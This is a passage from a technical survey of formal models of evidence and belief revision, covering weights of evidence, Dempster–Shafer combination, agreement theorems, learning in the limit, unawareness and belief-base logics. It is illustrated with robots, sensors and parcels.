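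Halpern and Pucella have in mind practical cases such as a program that monitors a computer system for intruders. The program can accumulate evidence if it has data on how often intruders and ordinary users behave in a certain way, even if it has no reasonable prior for whether a given user is an intruder. But if one user in a hundred was an intruder and the program quarantined everyone whose behaviour gave "intruder" a weight of 8/9, more than nine in ten of those quarantined would be innocent.

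In the formal language, w(ob, h) is the weight, Pr⁰(h) is the prior and Pr(h) is the posterior. A world specifies the true hypothesis, the actual observation, a prior and an evidence space, so two worlds can differ only in the agent's beliefs. Some statements hold without an exact prior. For instance, if an observation gives h a weight of 2/3 and the prior for h is at least 1/100, then the posterior is at least 2/101.

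An agent may also know only a range for its prior. Halpern and Pucella suggest representing this with a set of possible worlds that have different priors but the same evidence space. Suppose the agent knows that the prior for h is between 1/10 and 1/2, and an observation gives h a weight of 3/4. It then knows that the posterior for h is between 1/4 and 3/4.

### What numbers add and what they demand

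In the case of the locksmith and the couriers, suppose the locksmith is right 99 times in 100 and each courier is right three times in four, whether the door is locked or not. The locksmith reports that the door is locked, and the couriers independently report that it is unlocked. Each courier multiplies the odds in favour of "unlocked" by 3, and the locksmith divides them by 99. Four couriers are not quite enough, since 3⁴ = 81 is less than 99, and "unlocked" gets a weight of 9/20. A fifth courier raises this to 27/38, or about 0.71.

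Five messages with the same content count as one in an evidence model but as five when the evidence is weighted. Counting all five is right only if the couriers are independent. If four of them repeated what the first had told them, the robot should count one report, and multiplying all five weights would make it far too confident.

A combined weight also doesn't show which observations produced it. A robot with no evidence about the lock assigns a weight of 1/2 to each of "locked" and "unlocked". A robot with two conflicting reports from equally reliable couriers assigns the same weights, although evidence sets distinguish the two cases. Halpern and Pucella's logic for repeated observations keeps the reports separate because it represents the agent's state by the whole sequence of observations.

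Weights also require a likelihood for every observation under every hypothesis. To use a courier's message, the robot needs to know how often the courier says "unlocked" when the door is locked. If it has never checked the courier's reports, it may have no basis for choosing a number. An evidence set {u} requires only that the robot has received and accepted the message.

Nor can a designer simply fill in the weights directly. Suppose there are three hypotheses and two possible observations, with these weights:

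| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observation | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Second observation | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each row adds up to 1, but Halpern and Pucella show that no likelihoods could produce this table. In the first row, the first observation is equally likely under h₁ and h₂. Since one of the two observations must occur, the second must also be equally likely under both. But in the second row, the second observation is twice as likely under h₂ as under h₁. A program that assigns separate confidence scores to each observation could easily produce a table with the same inconsistency.

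The list of hypotheses must also be complete, because the weights compare only the hypotheses on it. Suppose a robot considers two possibilities, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four, and then sees twenty tails in a row. This gives "fair" a weight of more than 0.999999, although a fair coin produces twenty tails only about once in a million attempts. The sensible conclusion is that the coin has two tails or some other bias that the robot did not consider. The unnormalised likelihoods are tiny under both hypotheses, which would alert the robot to the problem, but dividing them by their sum removes this warning.

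### When the likelihoods are uncertain

A hypothesis may also fail to determine how likely an observation is. Halpern and Pucella's *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* describes a game in which Alice has two coins, one double-headed and one that lands heads with probability 3/4. She chooses one, and Zoe then picks either that coin or Bob's fair coin and tosses it. The coin lands heads, and the question is how strongly this supports the hypothesis that Zoe tossed Alice's coin.

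Splitting the hypothesis "Alice's coin" in two and adding the weights of the parts overstates the evidence for it. A head has probability 1 if the coin is Alice's double-headed one, 3/4 if it is her biased one and 1/2 if it is Bob's, so the weights are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. The first two add up to 7/9. But if Alice certainly had the double-headed coin, a head would give "Alice's coin" a weight of only 2/3, and allowing for her other coin, which is less likely to land heads, should not increase that weight.

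Weights should not be added as if they were probabilities. Suppose the prior for "Alice's coin" is 1 in 100. If we treat the sum, 7/9, as its weight, the posterior is about 3.4%. The correct posterior depends on how likely Alice was to choose each coin, but it always lies between 1.5% (if she certainly chose the biased one) and 2.0% (if she certainly chose the double-headed one).

Halpern and Pucella instead use one evidence space for each possible likelihood function. In the first space Alice's coin is double-headed, and in the second it is biased; both compare it with Bob's coin. If the coin lands heads, the hypothesis that it is Alice's gets a weight of 2/3 in the first space and 3/5 in the second. The agent does not know which space is right, so its evidence is the range from 3/5 to 2/3. Depending on the decision, it can act on the lowest weight, the highest, or some other function of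 the range.

Keeping the spaces separate matters when there are several observations. Suppose Zoe tosses the same coin three times and gets two heads and a tail. If Alice chose the double-headed coin, the tail must have come from Bob's coin, so "Alice's coin" has a weight of 0. If she chose the biased one, the weight is 9/17, or about 0.53. But if we took the most favourable likelihood for each toss separately, we would use the double-headed coin for the heads and the biased one for the tail. The weight would then be 2/3, which neither coin gives on its own. Halpern and Pucella give the example of a robot whose distance sensor came from one of two factories, one of which makes more reliable sensors. The robot can interpret all its readings as coming from the first factory's sensor or all as coming from the second's, but it cannot switch between factories from one reading to the next.

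The range can be too wide to be useful. In another of their examples, a sensor reports the distance to a wall correctly half the time, one unit too low a quarter of the time, and one unit too high a quarter of the time. The robot needs to determine whether the wall is "far", meaning more than three units away. Suppose the reading is 4. If the only possible distances are 10 and 3, the reading rules out 10, so "far" has a weight of 0. If they are 4 and 1, the reading rules out 1, so "far" has a weight of 1. So if the robot knows nothing about how probable the individual distances are, its range extends from 0 to 1. A prior over distances could narrow this range, but weights of evidence were supposed to make a prior unnecessary.

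### Uncertain reports that contradict each other

Dempster–Shafer theory allows an agent to be uncertain about a report without assigning a likelihood to it under every hypothesis. The agent distributes a total **mass** of 1 over sets of worlds. If a robot is 75% certain of a report that the door is unlocked, it puts a mass of 0.75 on {u} and the remaining 0.25 on the set of all worlds. The 0.25 represents uncertainty about the report and does not count in favour of "locked". The degree of belief in a proposition is the total mass of its subsets. A robot with no evidence therefore has a degree of belief of 0 in both "locked" and "unlocked". If it receives contradictory reports from two sources and is 75% certain of each, its degree of belief in each proposition is 3/7.

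Dempster's rule combines two mass functions m₁ and m₂. For any non-empty set C,

m(C) = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) / K,

where the sum runs over all A and B whose intersection is C, and K is the total mass of the pairs that have a non-empty intersection. Halpern and Pucella's rule for combining weights is the special case where all the mass is on single hypotheses.

Dividing by K discards every combination of contradictory reports, which can produce strange results. In a well-known example from Lotfi Zadeh, two doctors each give a brain tumour a mass of 0.01, but one gives meningitis 0.99 and the other gives concussion 0.99. Each doctor rules out the other's preferred diagnosis, so Dempster's rule gives the tumour a mass of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. This is correct if each doctor really can rule out the other's preferred diagnosis, but a doctor who only thinks it very unlikely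 should give it a small positive mass instead of zero.

Topological evidence models handle contradictions better than Dempster-Shafer theory does, but they treat every report as equally certain. *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün, 2023) therefore combines the two theories, and also lets the agent decide how demanding to be about evidence. In the paper's example, two cars with the same sensors detect the same object on the road. One is fully autonomous and must not miss a pedestrian. The other assists a human driver and should avoid false alarms. Both cars' sensors report that the object is moving (90% certain), that it is a motorbike (75%) and that it is a pedestrian (45%). The object may be a motorcyclist without a helmet.

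There are six worlds, since the object may be a motorbike, a pedestrian or something else, and may be moving or still. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every selection of reports, multiply the certainties of the selected reports by the uncertainties of the others. This gives the mass of the selection.
2. Assign each mass to a set of worlds. In the version below, consistent reports go to their intersection. If the selected reports conflict, we take the worlds left by each maximal consistent combination and form their union.
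3. Keep only the sets that the agent accepts as justifications, and rescale their masses so that they add up to 1.

| Selected reports | Mass | Set of worlds | Does the driver-assist car keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.014 | all six | yes |
| moving | 0.124 | moving | yes |
| motorbike | 0.041 | motorbike | no |
| pedestrian | 0.011 | pedestrian | no |
| moving, motorbike | 0.371 | moving motorbike | no |
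| moving, pedestrian | 0.101 | moving pedestrian | no |
| motorbike, pedestrian | 0.034 | motorbike or pedestrian | yes |
| all three | 0.304 | moving motorbike or moving pedestrian | yes |

The autonomous car accepts every argument, even one that conflicts with other evidence. Its degree of belief is about 0.9 that the object is moving and about 0.11 that it is a pedestrian, which gives it some reason to stop. The driver-assist car accepts only arguments that are consistent with all the evidence, as topological models require of a justification. Its degree of belief is also about 0.9 that the object is moving, but 0 that it is a pedestrian.

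The driver-assist car has a degree of belief of 0 both that the object is a pedestrian and that it is *not*, because none of the sets it keeps settles the question. Pinto Prieto and colleagues' description of the car as rejecting the possibility of a pedestrian is therefore too strong. If its designer treated a belief of 0 in a pedestrian as evidence of safety, the car would respond to an unresolved conflict between its sensors as if the road were clear.

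The model includes both theories it combines as special cases. If the agent accepts every argument and always assigns masses to intersections, the model gives Dempster's rule. If the agent accepts only topological justifications and assigns masses as in the table, its degree of belief in a proposition is positive exactly when the topological model's agent believes that proposition. Degrees of belief are hard to compute. The number of selections doubles with each additional report, and Pinto Prieto and colleagues prove that calculating a degree of belief is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula.

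### How far can agents with the same prior disagree?

We can also use numbers to measure disagreement between agents. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents start from the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. The common prior is essential, because agents with different priors can share all their evidence and still disagree. If Alice and Bob both watch a coin land heads three times, with priors of 1% and 50% that it is double-headed, they can tell each other everything and still have posteriors of 7.5% and 89%.

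Common knowledge is also a demanding condition. Monderer and Samet weakened it to common p-belief, and Neeman later refined their result. An agent **p-believes** an event if its posterior for that event is at least p. An event E is **common p-belief** if there is a true event Z such that, whenever Z is true, every agent p-believes both Z and E. Under the refined theorem, if agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

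For example, suppose a parcel is in one of eleven lockers, all equally likely. One robot can see whether it is in locker 11, and another can see whether it is in locker 1. The parcel is in locker 5. The first robot rules out locker 11, so its probability that the parcel is in one of the first three lockers is 3/10. The second rules out locker 1, so its probability is 2/10. The robots have these posteriors whenever the parcel is in one of lockers 2 to 10, and each robot then gives that event a probability of 9/10. The posteriors are therefore common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 0.1, the maximum the theorem allows.

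Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, ask how much of this still holds without probabilities. They use plausibility measures, which assign a value to each set of worlds. The values need not be numbers and some may be incomparable, but a set must be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, show that probabilities, Dempster–Shafer belief functions and several kinds of ranking are special cases of plausibility measures.

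Friedman and Halpern count φ as believed if the agent knows that φ is more plausible than its negation. This often, but not always, agrees with counting φ as believed if it is true at the most plausible worlds. If a robot gives its three worlds u, n and k probability 1/3 each, it believes that u is not the actual world, because this has probability 2/3. It believes the same of n and k. These three beliefs cannot all be true, although the robot's probabilities are consistent. A plausibility ordering with the three worlds tied at the top gives the robot none of these beliefs.

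The disagreement theorem needs more structure than a plausibility measure alone provides. Stating that two values differ by at most a given amount requires subtraction, so Pacuit and Yang require a form of addition. They also require an averaging property: if the plausibility of E lies between a and b on each of several separate sets, it also lies between a and b on their union. They prove one version of the theorem that also uses a multiplication that works like the chain rule for conditional probabilities, and another that replaces multiplication with conditions that make certain plausibilities comparable.

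Pacuit and Yang say their results cover conditional probabilities, lexicographic probabilities and some models that use only orderings. Where the conditions fail, the theorem typically fails or becomes trivial. A possibility measure, for example, gives a set the same value as its most possible world. Adding a less possible world to the set leaves that value unchanged, so we cannot recover the added world's contribution by subtraction.

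## Learning from a stream of data: which hypotheses evidence can settle

The models so far determine what an agent believes given its current evidence. We can also ask whether its beliefs will settle on the truth if true evidence keeps arriving. *Belief Revision as a Truth-Tracking Process* (2011) announced the first answers for the upgrade policies of plausibility models, and Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets give the proofs in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (2019). Their standard of success comes from formal learning theory, in particular E. Mark Gold's 1960s work on how a learner could identify a language from examples.

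Their model has four parts:

- **Worlds.** The set of worlds is the learner's hypothesis space. It may be infinite, as long as we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- **Observable properties.** Each is a set of worlds, and no two worlds have exactly the same observable properties.
- **A data stream**, which is an infinite sequence of observable properties. It is sound for a world if every property in it is true there, and complete if it includes every observable property that is true there.
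- **A learner**, which is a function from finite sequences of observations to conjectures. A conjecture is a set of worlds.

A learner **identifies a world s in the limit** if, on every data stream that is sound and complete for s, its conjecture is {s} from some stage onward. A hypothesis space is learnable if a single learner identifies all its worlds in the limit.

In identification in the limit, the learner may change its mind any finite number of times and need not know when it has reached the truth. Finite identification is stricter because the learner must wait until it is certain and then make a single, correct conjecture. Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2015), in *Learning Actions Models*, apply both standards to agents that learn what actions do. Deterministic actions are finitely identifiable, but non-deterministic ones are only identifiable in the limit. If a robot knows that a button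 always has the same effect in the same situation, one press shows what that effect is. If the effect may vary, the robot can't be certain that the button only opens the door, even after it has done so a hundred times.

### Gold's example

Suppose a program prints numbers forever, with repeats, and a learner has to work out which set the numbers come from. The possible sets are {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on. The program prints only numbers in its set and eventually prints all of them. The learner gets only positive data, meaning it can observe that a number is in the set but never that a number is missing from it.

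The learner succeeds if it ranks smaller sets as more plausible and deletes the sets that its observations rule out. It then always conjectures the smallest set that contains everything printed so far. If the true set is {0, 1, 2, 3}, the learner has the right answer as soon as 3 appears and never changes it. But it can never be certain, because a 4 might still appear.

We can also reverse the ranking, so that larger sets are more plausible. There is no largest set, so we use the definition of belief for rankings without a top, under which the learner believes whatever is true at all sufficiently plausible worlds. Before any data arrives, for each number, the learner believes that the program prints it. Each observation rules out only some of the smaller sets, so none of these beliefs ever changes. The learner never settles on the true set, even though it receives the same data as before.

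The depot robot in the topological models had this reversed ranking, because larger totals made more of its messages true. To learn from positive data, an agent needs a prior ranking that favours worlds where fewer observations would be true, because those are the worlds that further observations could rule out.

Finally, add the set of all natural numbers to the family, with the smaller sets still in it. No learner can identify every set in this larger family. To see why, suppose that one could, and choose the stream to suit it:

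1. Print 0 repeatedly until the learner conjectures {0}. It must do so eventually, because an endless stream of zeros is sound and complete for {0}.
2. Then print 1 repeatedly until the learner conjectures {0, 1}, which it must do for the same reason.
3. Continue with 2, 3 and so on.

The resulting stream contains every natural number, so it is sound and complete for the set of all natural numbers. But the learner changes its conjecture infinitely often, so it never settles, which contradicts the assumption. The argument applies to every possible learner, so a better prior would not help.

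Baltag and colleagues adapt a general test from Dana Angluin's 1980 work. A family of sets is learnable if and only if each set has a finite sample, called a **tell-tale**, that none of the set's proper subsets in the family contains. The sample {3} is a tell-tale for {0, 1, 2, 3}. The set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite sample also fits inside one of the finite sets.

The difficulty comes from the lack of negative data. If the learner could also observe that the program never prints a certain number, the larger family would be learnable. The learner could put the set of all numbers first in its ranking, followed by {0}, {0, 1} and so on. If the true set were {0, 1, 2, 3}, the report "it never prints 4" would rule out the set of all numbers.

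### Which revision methods can learn everything learnable

Baltag and colleagues compare the three methods introduced earlier for handling a message. Conditioning deletes the worlds where the message is false, lexicographic revision (the radical upgrade) promotes all the worlds where it is true, and minimal revision (the conservative upgrade) promotes only the most plausible of them. A method is **universal** if, for every learnable hypothesis space, there is some prior ranking from which it identifies every world in the limit.

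Conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal. The proof for conditioning builds the prior from tell-tales by ranking each set above every other set that contains its tell-tale. The tell-tales may need a few extra members to keep these comparisons from forming a cycle. Once the tell-tale of the true set has appeared in the data, every set that the learner has not deleted contains that tell-tale and therefore ranks below the true set. Since true observations never delete the true set, it stays at the top. Lexicographic revision keeps the worlds that conditioning deletes, but on true data it has the same worlds at the top.

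Minimal revision is not universal. The robot's three worlds are enough for a counterexample: u (unlocked), n (locked, nobody around) and k (locked, porter with a key). The observable properties are "delivery is possible", {u, k}, and "the door is locked", {n, k}. If u is the actual world, the robot only ever observes that delivery is possible, which is also true at k, so it can learn that u is actual only if u ranks above k from the start. For the same reason, n must rank above k. The table starts from the ranking u, n, k and shows what happens when k is the actual world and the two observations alternate.

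| Observation | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | u, n, k | u, n, k | u, n, k |
| locked | n, k | n, k, u | n, u, k |
| delivery is possible | k | k, u, n | u, n, k |
| locked | k | k, n, u | n, u, k |

Under minimal revision, the robot alternates between u and n forever. The actual world, k, is the only one where both observations are true, but it never moves up because it is never the best world for either observation. Baltag and colleagues attribute this weakness to minimal revision changing nothing when the agent already believes the message. For example, if the ranking is n, u, k and the robot observes that the door is locked, minimal revision leaves k last. Lexicographic revision moves k above u, so the ranking retains some of the message's information.

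Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, show that minimal revision still succeeds in many cases. It can learn every finitely identifiable space if the learner starts with all worlds equally plausible. It can therefore learn any finite space from positive and negative data. Suppose the robot could also observe that the door is unlocked or that delivery is impossible. If it started with all three worlds equally plausible, observing "locked" would make n and k tie as the most plausible, and then observing "delivery is possible" would make k the single most plausible world.

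The prior matters more for minimal revision than for the other two methods. Even with the extra observations, a robot that starts from u, n, k and uses minimal revision never identifies k, but it would succeed from any ranking with conditioning or lexicographic revision. Baccini and colleagues characterise the priors that work for minimal revision on finite spaces. Every world must be among the most plausible worlds consistent with at least one observation. If another world ties with it for that observation, the first world must also be among the most plausible for a second observation, and the other world must not be. They also prove that, when all observations are true, a prior works for conditioning if and only if it works for lexicographic revision.

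These results show only what is possible in principle. A universal method needs a suitable prior ranking for each hypothesis space, so the designer has to consider all the hypotheses in the space when choosing it. The results also don't limit how long learning takes or how much computation it requires.

### Rankings without a most plausible world

Universality also requires some rankings that the simplest plausibility models exclude. Suppose the possible sets are {0, 1, 2, …}, {1, 2, 3, …}, {2, 3, 4, …} and so on. The learner can identify the true set by conjecturing that it starts at the smallest number printed so far. As in Gold's example, this means ranking smaller sets as more plausible, but every set here contains a smaller one, so no set is the most plausible.

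A ranking is **well-founded** if it has no infinite sequence of ever more plausible worlds. A well-founded ranking fails here because it must start with a most plausible set, say the numbers from 5 upwards. If the true set is the numbers from 8 upwards, every number the program prints is also in the set from 5 upwards. A conservative learner keeps its conjecture as long as the data agree with it, so it never abandons the wrong set. Baltag and colleagues conclude that no conservative revision method can learn everything learnable if it is restricted to well-founded priors.

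With the other kind of ranking, the learner's beliefs can be jointly inconsistent. Before the first observation, the learner believes of every number that the program does not print it, although it knows that the program prints something. Any finite number of these beliefs are consistent, as with the depot robot. In this example the inconsistency ends when the first number is printed, because only finitely many sets then remain. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) describes occasional inconsistency of this kind as unavoidable if a learning method is to be universal. With positive and negative data it can be avoided, because conditioning and lexicographic revision then succeed from any ranking that places only finitely many worlds above each world.

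### Learning when some observations are false

Baltag and colleagues also allow for errors. They call a stream **fair** if it is complete, contains only finitely many errors, and eventually corrects each one by reporting the opposite. Conditioning fails on such streams because the first error deletes the actual world. Lexicographic revision remains universal when both positive and negative data are available. Each correction ranks all the worlds where the erroneous message is false above those where it is true, which cancels the error's effect.

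When some of the data are false, minimal revision can fail even on finite spaces, where it would succeed if all the data were true. Baccini and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, retold here as a story. The robot has to determine whether a door is locked and whether a porter is there, and it initially finds all four combinations equally plausible. In fact the door is locked and the porter is there. The robot first receives two false messages, "unlocked" and "no porter", then "porter", and from then on only "locked".

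After the two errors, both locked worlds are tied at the bottom of the ranking. The message "porter" moves up only the best porter world, which is unlocked. When "locked" arrives, both locked worlds move to the top, still tied, and stay there. The robot has received a correct message about the porter but ends up with no belief about whether he is there. With lexicographic revision, it would believe that he is.

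Fairness is a strong assumption. A sensor that keeps making errors, however rarely, violates it, and so does a source that never retracts a mistake.

### Which questions are solvable

An agent often needs to answer only one question, not describe the whole world. A question divides the possible worlds into non-overlapping sets, one for each answer. It is **solvable** if some learner, on any sound and complete stream, eventually believes the true answer and never stops believing it.

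Baltag and colleagues use the topology generated by the observable properties to say which questions are solvable. As in Bjorndahl and Özgün's work, the open sets represent what the agent could observe, not the evidence it already has. Finitely many observations can establish an open proposition whenever it is true, and can refute a closed one (the complement of an open set) whenever it is false. A **locally closed** set is the intersection of an open set and a closed set. For instance, "the program prints exactly 0 to 3" is the intersection of "it prints 3", which observation can establish, and "it prints nothing above 3", which observation can refute.

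Baltag and colleagues prove that a question is solvable if and only if we can divide its answers into countably many locally closed pieces. A hypothesis space is therefore learnable exactly when it is countable and each world is locally closed.

In the family that includes the set of all numbers, any locally closed piece that contains the infinite set also contains all the finite sets beyond some size. Under this condition, a question is therefore solvable only if its answer is the same for the infinite set and all sufficiently large finite sets. "Does the program print 10?" meets this requirement, but no amount of data will settle "Does it print infinitely many numbers?", because the answer is yes for the infinite set and no for every finite set.

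A question can also be solvable when the complete truth can't be learned. Suppose a robot measures a length with smaller and smaller margins of error. It can't identify the exact length in the limit, because there are uncountably many possible lengths but only countably many finite sequences of measurements. It can still settle whether the length is exactly one metre, by believing that it is until a measurement rules this out.

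Conditioning can solve every solvable question, but ranking the answers themselves may not be enough. Baltag and colleagues credit Konstantin Genin with a four-world counterexample, which we can again describe with a parcel. If the parcel is from the north, it arrives late if stamped and today if unstamped. If it is from the south, it arrives today if stamped and late if unstamped. The robot eventually sees the parcel's origin and any stamp, but it never observes that there is no stamp.

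Suppose the robot ranks only the two answers and puts "today" first. If the parcel is an unstamped one from the south, the robot sees that it came from the south but still considers a stamped parcel arriving today most plausible, and nothing it observes will correct this. If it puts "late" first, it makes the same mistake with unstamped parcels from the north. The robot can avoid both mistakes by ranking unstamped parcels above stamped ones, even though the question was not about stamps.

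*A dynamic logic for learning theory*, by Baltag, Gierasimczuk, Özgün, Vargas-Sandoval and Smets, provides a formal language for this setting. Like Bjorndahl and Özgün's logic, it evaluates statements relative to a world and the available evidence. It adds an operator [o], where [o]φ means that φ is true after observing o, and a learning operator L(o₁, …, oₙ) for the learner's conjecture after a finite sequence of observations. The logic has a complete axiom system, and the paper uses the logic to characterise several notions of knowledge, belief and learning.

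All these results assume that each observation is a set of worlds, which fails when the hypotheses are probabilities. As *Learning Probabilities* (2019) points out, no finite sequence of observations then rules out any hypothesis. If a coin lands heads either half the time or three times in four, every sequence of heads and tails is possible under both hypotheses. The exception is a hypothesis that gives an observed outcome a probability of zero, as when a double-headed coin is ruled out by a tail. Otherwise, the learner has to re-rank the hypotheses by how well they predict the data, as the weights of evidence do.

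### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The guarantees hold only if the actual world is in the hypothesis space from the beginning. Suppose the learner in Gold's original example considers only {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, but the program prints 0, 1 and 3. When 3 appears, the learner conjectures {0, 1, 2, 3} under all three revision methods and never changes this conjecture. It falsely believes that the program prints 2, and since it receives only positive data, no observation ever conflicts with this belief.

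Negative data would reveal that something is wrong, because no hypothesis fits all the data once the learner also hears that the program never prints 2. Conditioning then deletes every world, so the learner "knows" every statement. Under lexicographic or minimal revision, the learner alternates between two false beliefs as the reports repeat. It believes that the set is {0, 1} after each report that the program never prints 2, and {0, 1, 2, 3} after each report of a 3.

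An empty hypothesis space is easy to detect, but it shows only that either some report was false or the list of hypotheses was incomplete, not which. Endless alternation is harder to interpret, because at any given time a learner that will alternate forever looks the same as one that has not settled yet.

Dragomir (2013) discusses this limit on learning by elimination in *A Lewisian Argument Against Using Equivalence Accessibility Relations*. He cites David Lewis's remark that somebody who knew only the physics of 1871 would fail to consider some possibilities that we now recognise. Learning can therefore add possibilities as well as remove them. Dragomir regards the two processes as complementary, since elimination begins only after we have fixed a set of worlds. He proposes a one-way accessibility relation because we can conceive of the world as people pictured it in 2000 BCE, but they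 could not have conceived of ours. He suggests plausibility models as a possible solution. A plausibility ordering can be one-way, but it ranks only worlds already in the model, so it cannot add new ones.

### Adding new hypotheses

Models of unawareness explicitly represent possibilities that an agent has not thought of. The models of the economists Heifetz, Meier and Schipper contain several sets of worlds, each with its own vocabulary. An agent that has never thought of a question reasons with a set that leaves it out. When the agent becomes aware of the question, it moves to a richer set, in which each old world may split into several. The modeller has to supply the richer set in advance, so these models describe an agent becoming aware of a possibility but don't explain how it invents one.

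The learner must also rank the new worlds. Suppose it realises that the program may skip numbers, and adds all the other finite sets to its hypothesis space. If it ranks them all below the old ones, {0, 1, 2, 3} still ranks above {0, 1, 3}, so if the true set is {0, 1, 3}, the learner remains wrong forever on positive data. If it ranks every set above all the larger sets that contain it, it conjectures exactly the numbers it has seen and eventually finds the truth.

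Adding hypotheses can also make learning impossible. If the learner then realises that the program might print every number, and adds the set of all numbers to the family, no method can learn the whole family. An agent that considers more possibilities is less likely to have left out the truth, but its data may no longer be enough to settle which possibility is true.

For probabilities, Karni and Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 called **reverse Bayesianism**. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones stay the same. Suppose a robot gives "unlocked" a probability of 0.6 and "locked" 0.4, and then learns that there might be no door at all. If it gives the new possibility 0.2, the old ones become 0.48 and 0.32, still in the ratio 3 to 2. The rule does not determine the 0.2. Ordinary conditioning removes possibilities and rescales the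 rest, so conditioning on there being a door would restore the original 0.6 and 0.4.

The rule can go wrong if the new possibility also explains earlier evidence. Suppose the robot considered "locked" and "unlocked" equally likely, then pushed the door, which did not move. It expected this nine times in ten if the door was locked and one time in ten if it was unlocked, so its probability for "locked" rose to 0.9. Now it realises that an unlocked door might be jammed. If it splits the "unlocked" world in two and keeps the old ratio, "locked" stays at 0.9. But a jammed door would not have moved either, so the push was weaker evidence for "locked" than the robot thought.

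To fix this, the robot can apply the rule to its probabilities from before the push, and then update on the push again. If half of all unlocked doors are jammed and a jammed door never moves, the probability of "locked" falls to about 0.62. The robot can do this only if it has kept a record of the push, which neither its current probabilities nor a plausibility ranking would contain.

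## Agents with a written record: belief bases and language-model agents

Suppose a robot needs a four-digit code to open a door. The model has one world for each of the 10,000 possible codes, and the robot receives the note "the code is 97 × 89". The note is true only at world 8633, so the robot's evidence is {8633}, the same set it would have if the note had read "the code is 8633". A model that represents evidence as sets of worlds therefore implies that the robot believes the code is 8633, even if it can't multiply.

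This is the problem of logical omniscience. A set of worlds doesn't distinguish between two statements that are true at the same worlds, however hard it is to derive one from the other. Van Benthem and Pacuit's models limit omniscience a little, because evidence for each of two propositions need not be evidence for both together. But each piece of evidence still supports everything that follows from it, including every mathematical truth, since those hold at every world.

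The idealisation matters whenever we care about what an agent can't work out. In common encryption systems, the public key mathematically determines the private key, so a logically omniscient eavesdropper would know the private key and could read every message. Real eavesdroppers can't, because the calculation would take far too long.

### Lists of sentences and records of reasons

In the 1980s, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed **awareness logic**, which adds to the standard model a list of the sentences each agent is aware of at each world. An agent explicitly believes φ if φ is true at every accessible world and is on its list. If the robot's list contains "the code is 97 × 89" but not "the code is 8633", it explicitly believes only the first.

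The list can be any set of sentences, so awareness logic can describe almost any failure to draw a conclusion. But it doesn't explain the failure, because the modeller supplies the list separately from the evidence, and nothing in the model connects the multiplication to "8633" appearing on the list.

**Justification logic** records the reasoning itself. It began with Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs, which replaces "the agent knows A" with [t]A, "t is a justification for A". Bucheli, Kuznets and Studer (2010), in *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge*, set its axioms beside those of S4, the logic of truthful and positively introspective knowledge:

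| S4 | Logic of Proofs |
|---|---|
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | [t](A → B) → ([s]A → [t·s]B) |
| □A → A | [t]A → A |
| □A → □□A | [t]A → [!t][t]A |
| – | [t]A ∨ [s]A → [t+s]A |

The first S4 axiom is a source of omniscience because under it, an agent that knows A and knows that A implies B automatically knows B. In the Logic of Proofs, if t justifies "A implies B" and s justifies A, B still needs its own justification, t·s, which shows that the agent has combined the two. Suppose m is the note and c is a calculation showing that if the code is 97 × 89, then it is 8633. Then c·m justifies "the code is 8633", but m alone does not. The term !t is a check of t, and t+s keeps both justifications, so it justifies anything that either one justifies.

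Artemov proved that we can turn every theorem of S4 into a theorem of the Logic of Proofs by replacing each □ with a suitable term, and turn it back by replacing the terms with □. So if we credit the agent with everything for which some justification exists, it is omniscient again. The advantage of the Logic of Proofs is that justifications have a length, so we can say that an agent has only the short ones, or that a conclusion requires a long one.

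Under the second axiom, only true statements can have justifications, so a courier's false message can't justify anything in this logic. Logicians have built similar counterparts for weaker modal logics, including ones without this axiom.

Bucheli and colleagues extend the approach to several agents. Each agent has its own terms, and a list with one justification from each agent justifies "everybody knows A". Common knowledge of A would need an infinite list, since everybody must also know that everybody knows A, and so on. Bucheli and colleagues represent this list by a finite term. If A is true, and t justifies common knowledge that s justifies "everybody knows A" whenever A is true, then the term ind(t, s) justifies common knowledge of A.

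### Belief bases

In awareness logic and the usual models of justification logic, the modeller still has to supply an accessibility relation. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, objects that this leaves unexplained where an agent's possibilities come from. He instead computes the relation from the sentences the agent has stored.

A state has the form B = (B₁, …, Bₙ, V). Each Bᵢ is agent i's **belief base**, a set of formulas, and V is the set of basic statements that are true. A formula in a base can be about the facts or about what is in some agent's base. There is also a context, which contains all the states compatible with the agents' common ground, meaning what they all publicly take for granted. Three definitions complete the model:

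- Eᵢα ("i explicitly believes α") is true at B if and only if α is in Bᵢ.
- B′ is accessible to i from B if and only if every formula in Bᵢ is true at B′.
- Iᵢφ ("i implicitly believes φ") is true at B if and only if φ is true at every state in the context that is accessible to i from B.

The agent's hypothesis space is therefore the set of states in the context that make everything in its base true. The formulas in the base are the agent's evidence, and they do not settle anything that differs between those states.

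In a robot version of Lorini's two-agent example, robot 1's base contains "the door is locked" and "robot 2 explicitly believes that the door is locked". Robot 2's base contains only "the door is locked". Their common ground is that a locked door needs a key.

| Statement | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The door is locked | explicit belief | explicit belief |
| A key is needed | implicit belief only | implicit belief only |
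| The other robot explicitly believes that the door is locked | explicit belief | no belief |
| The other robot implicitly believes that a key is needed | implicit belief only | no belief |

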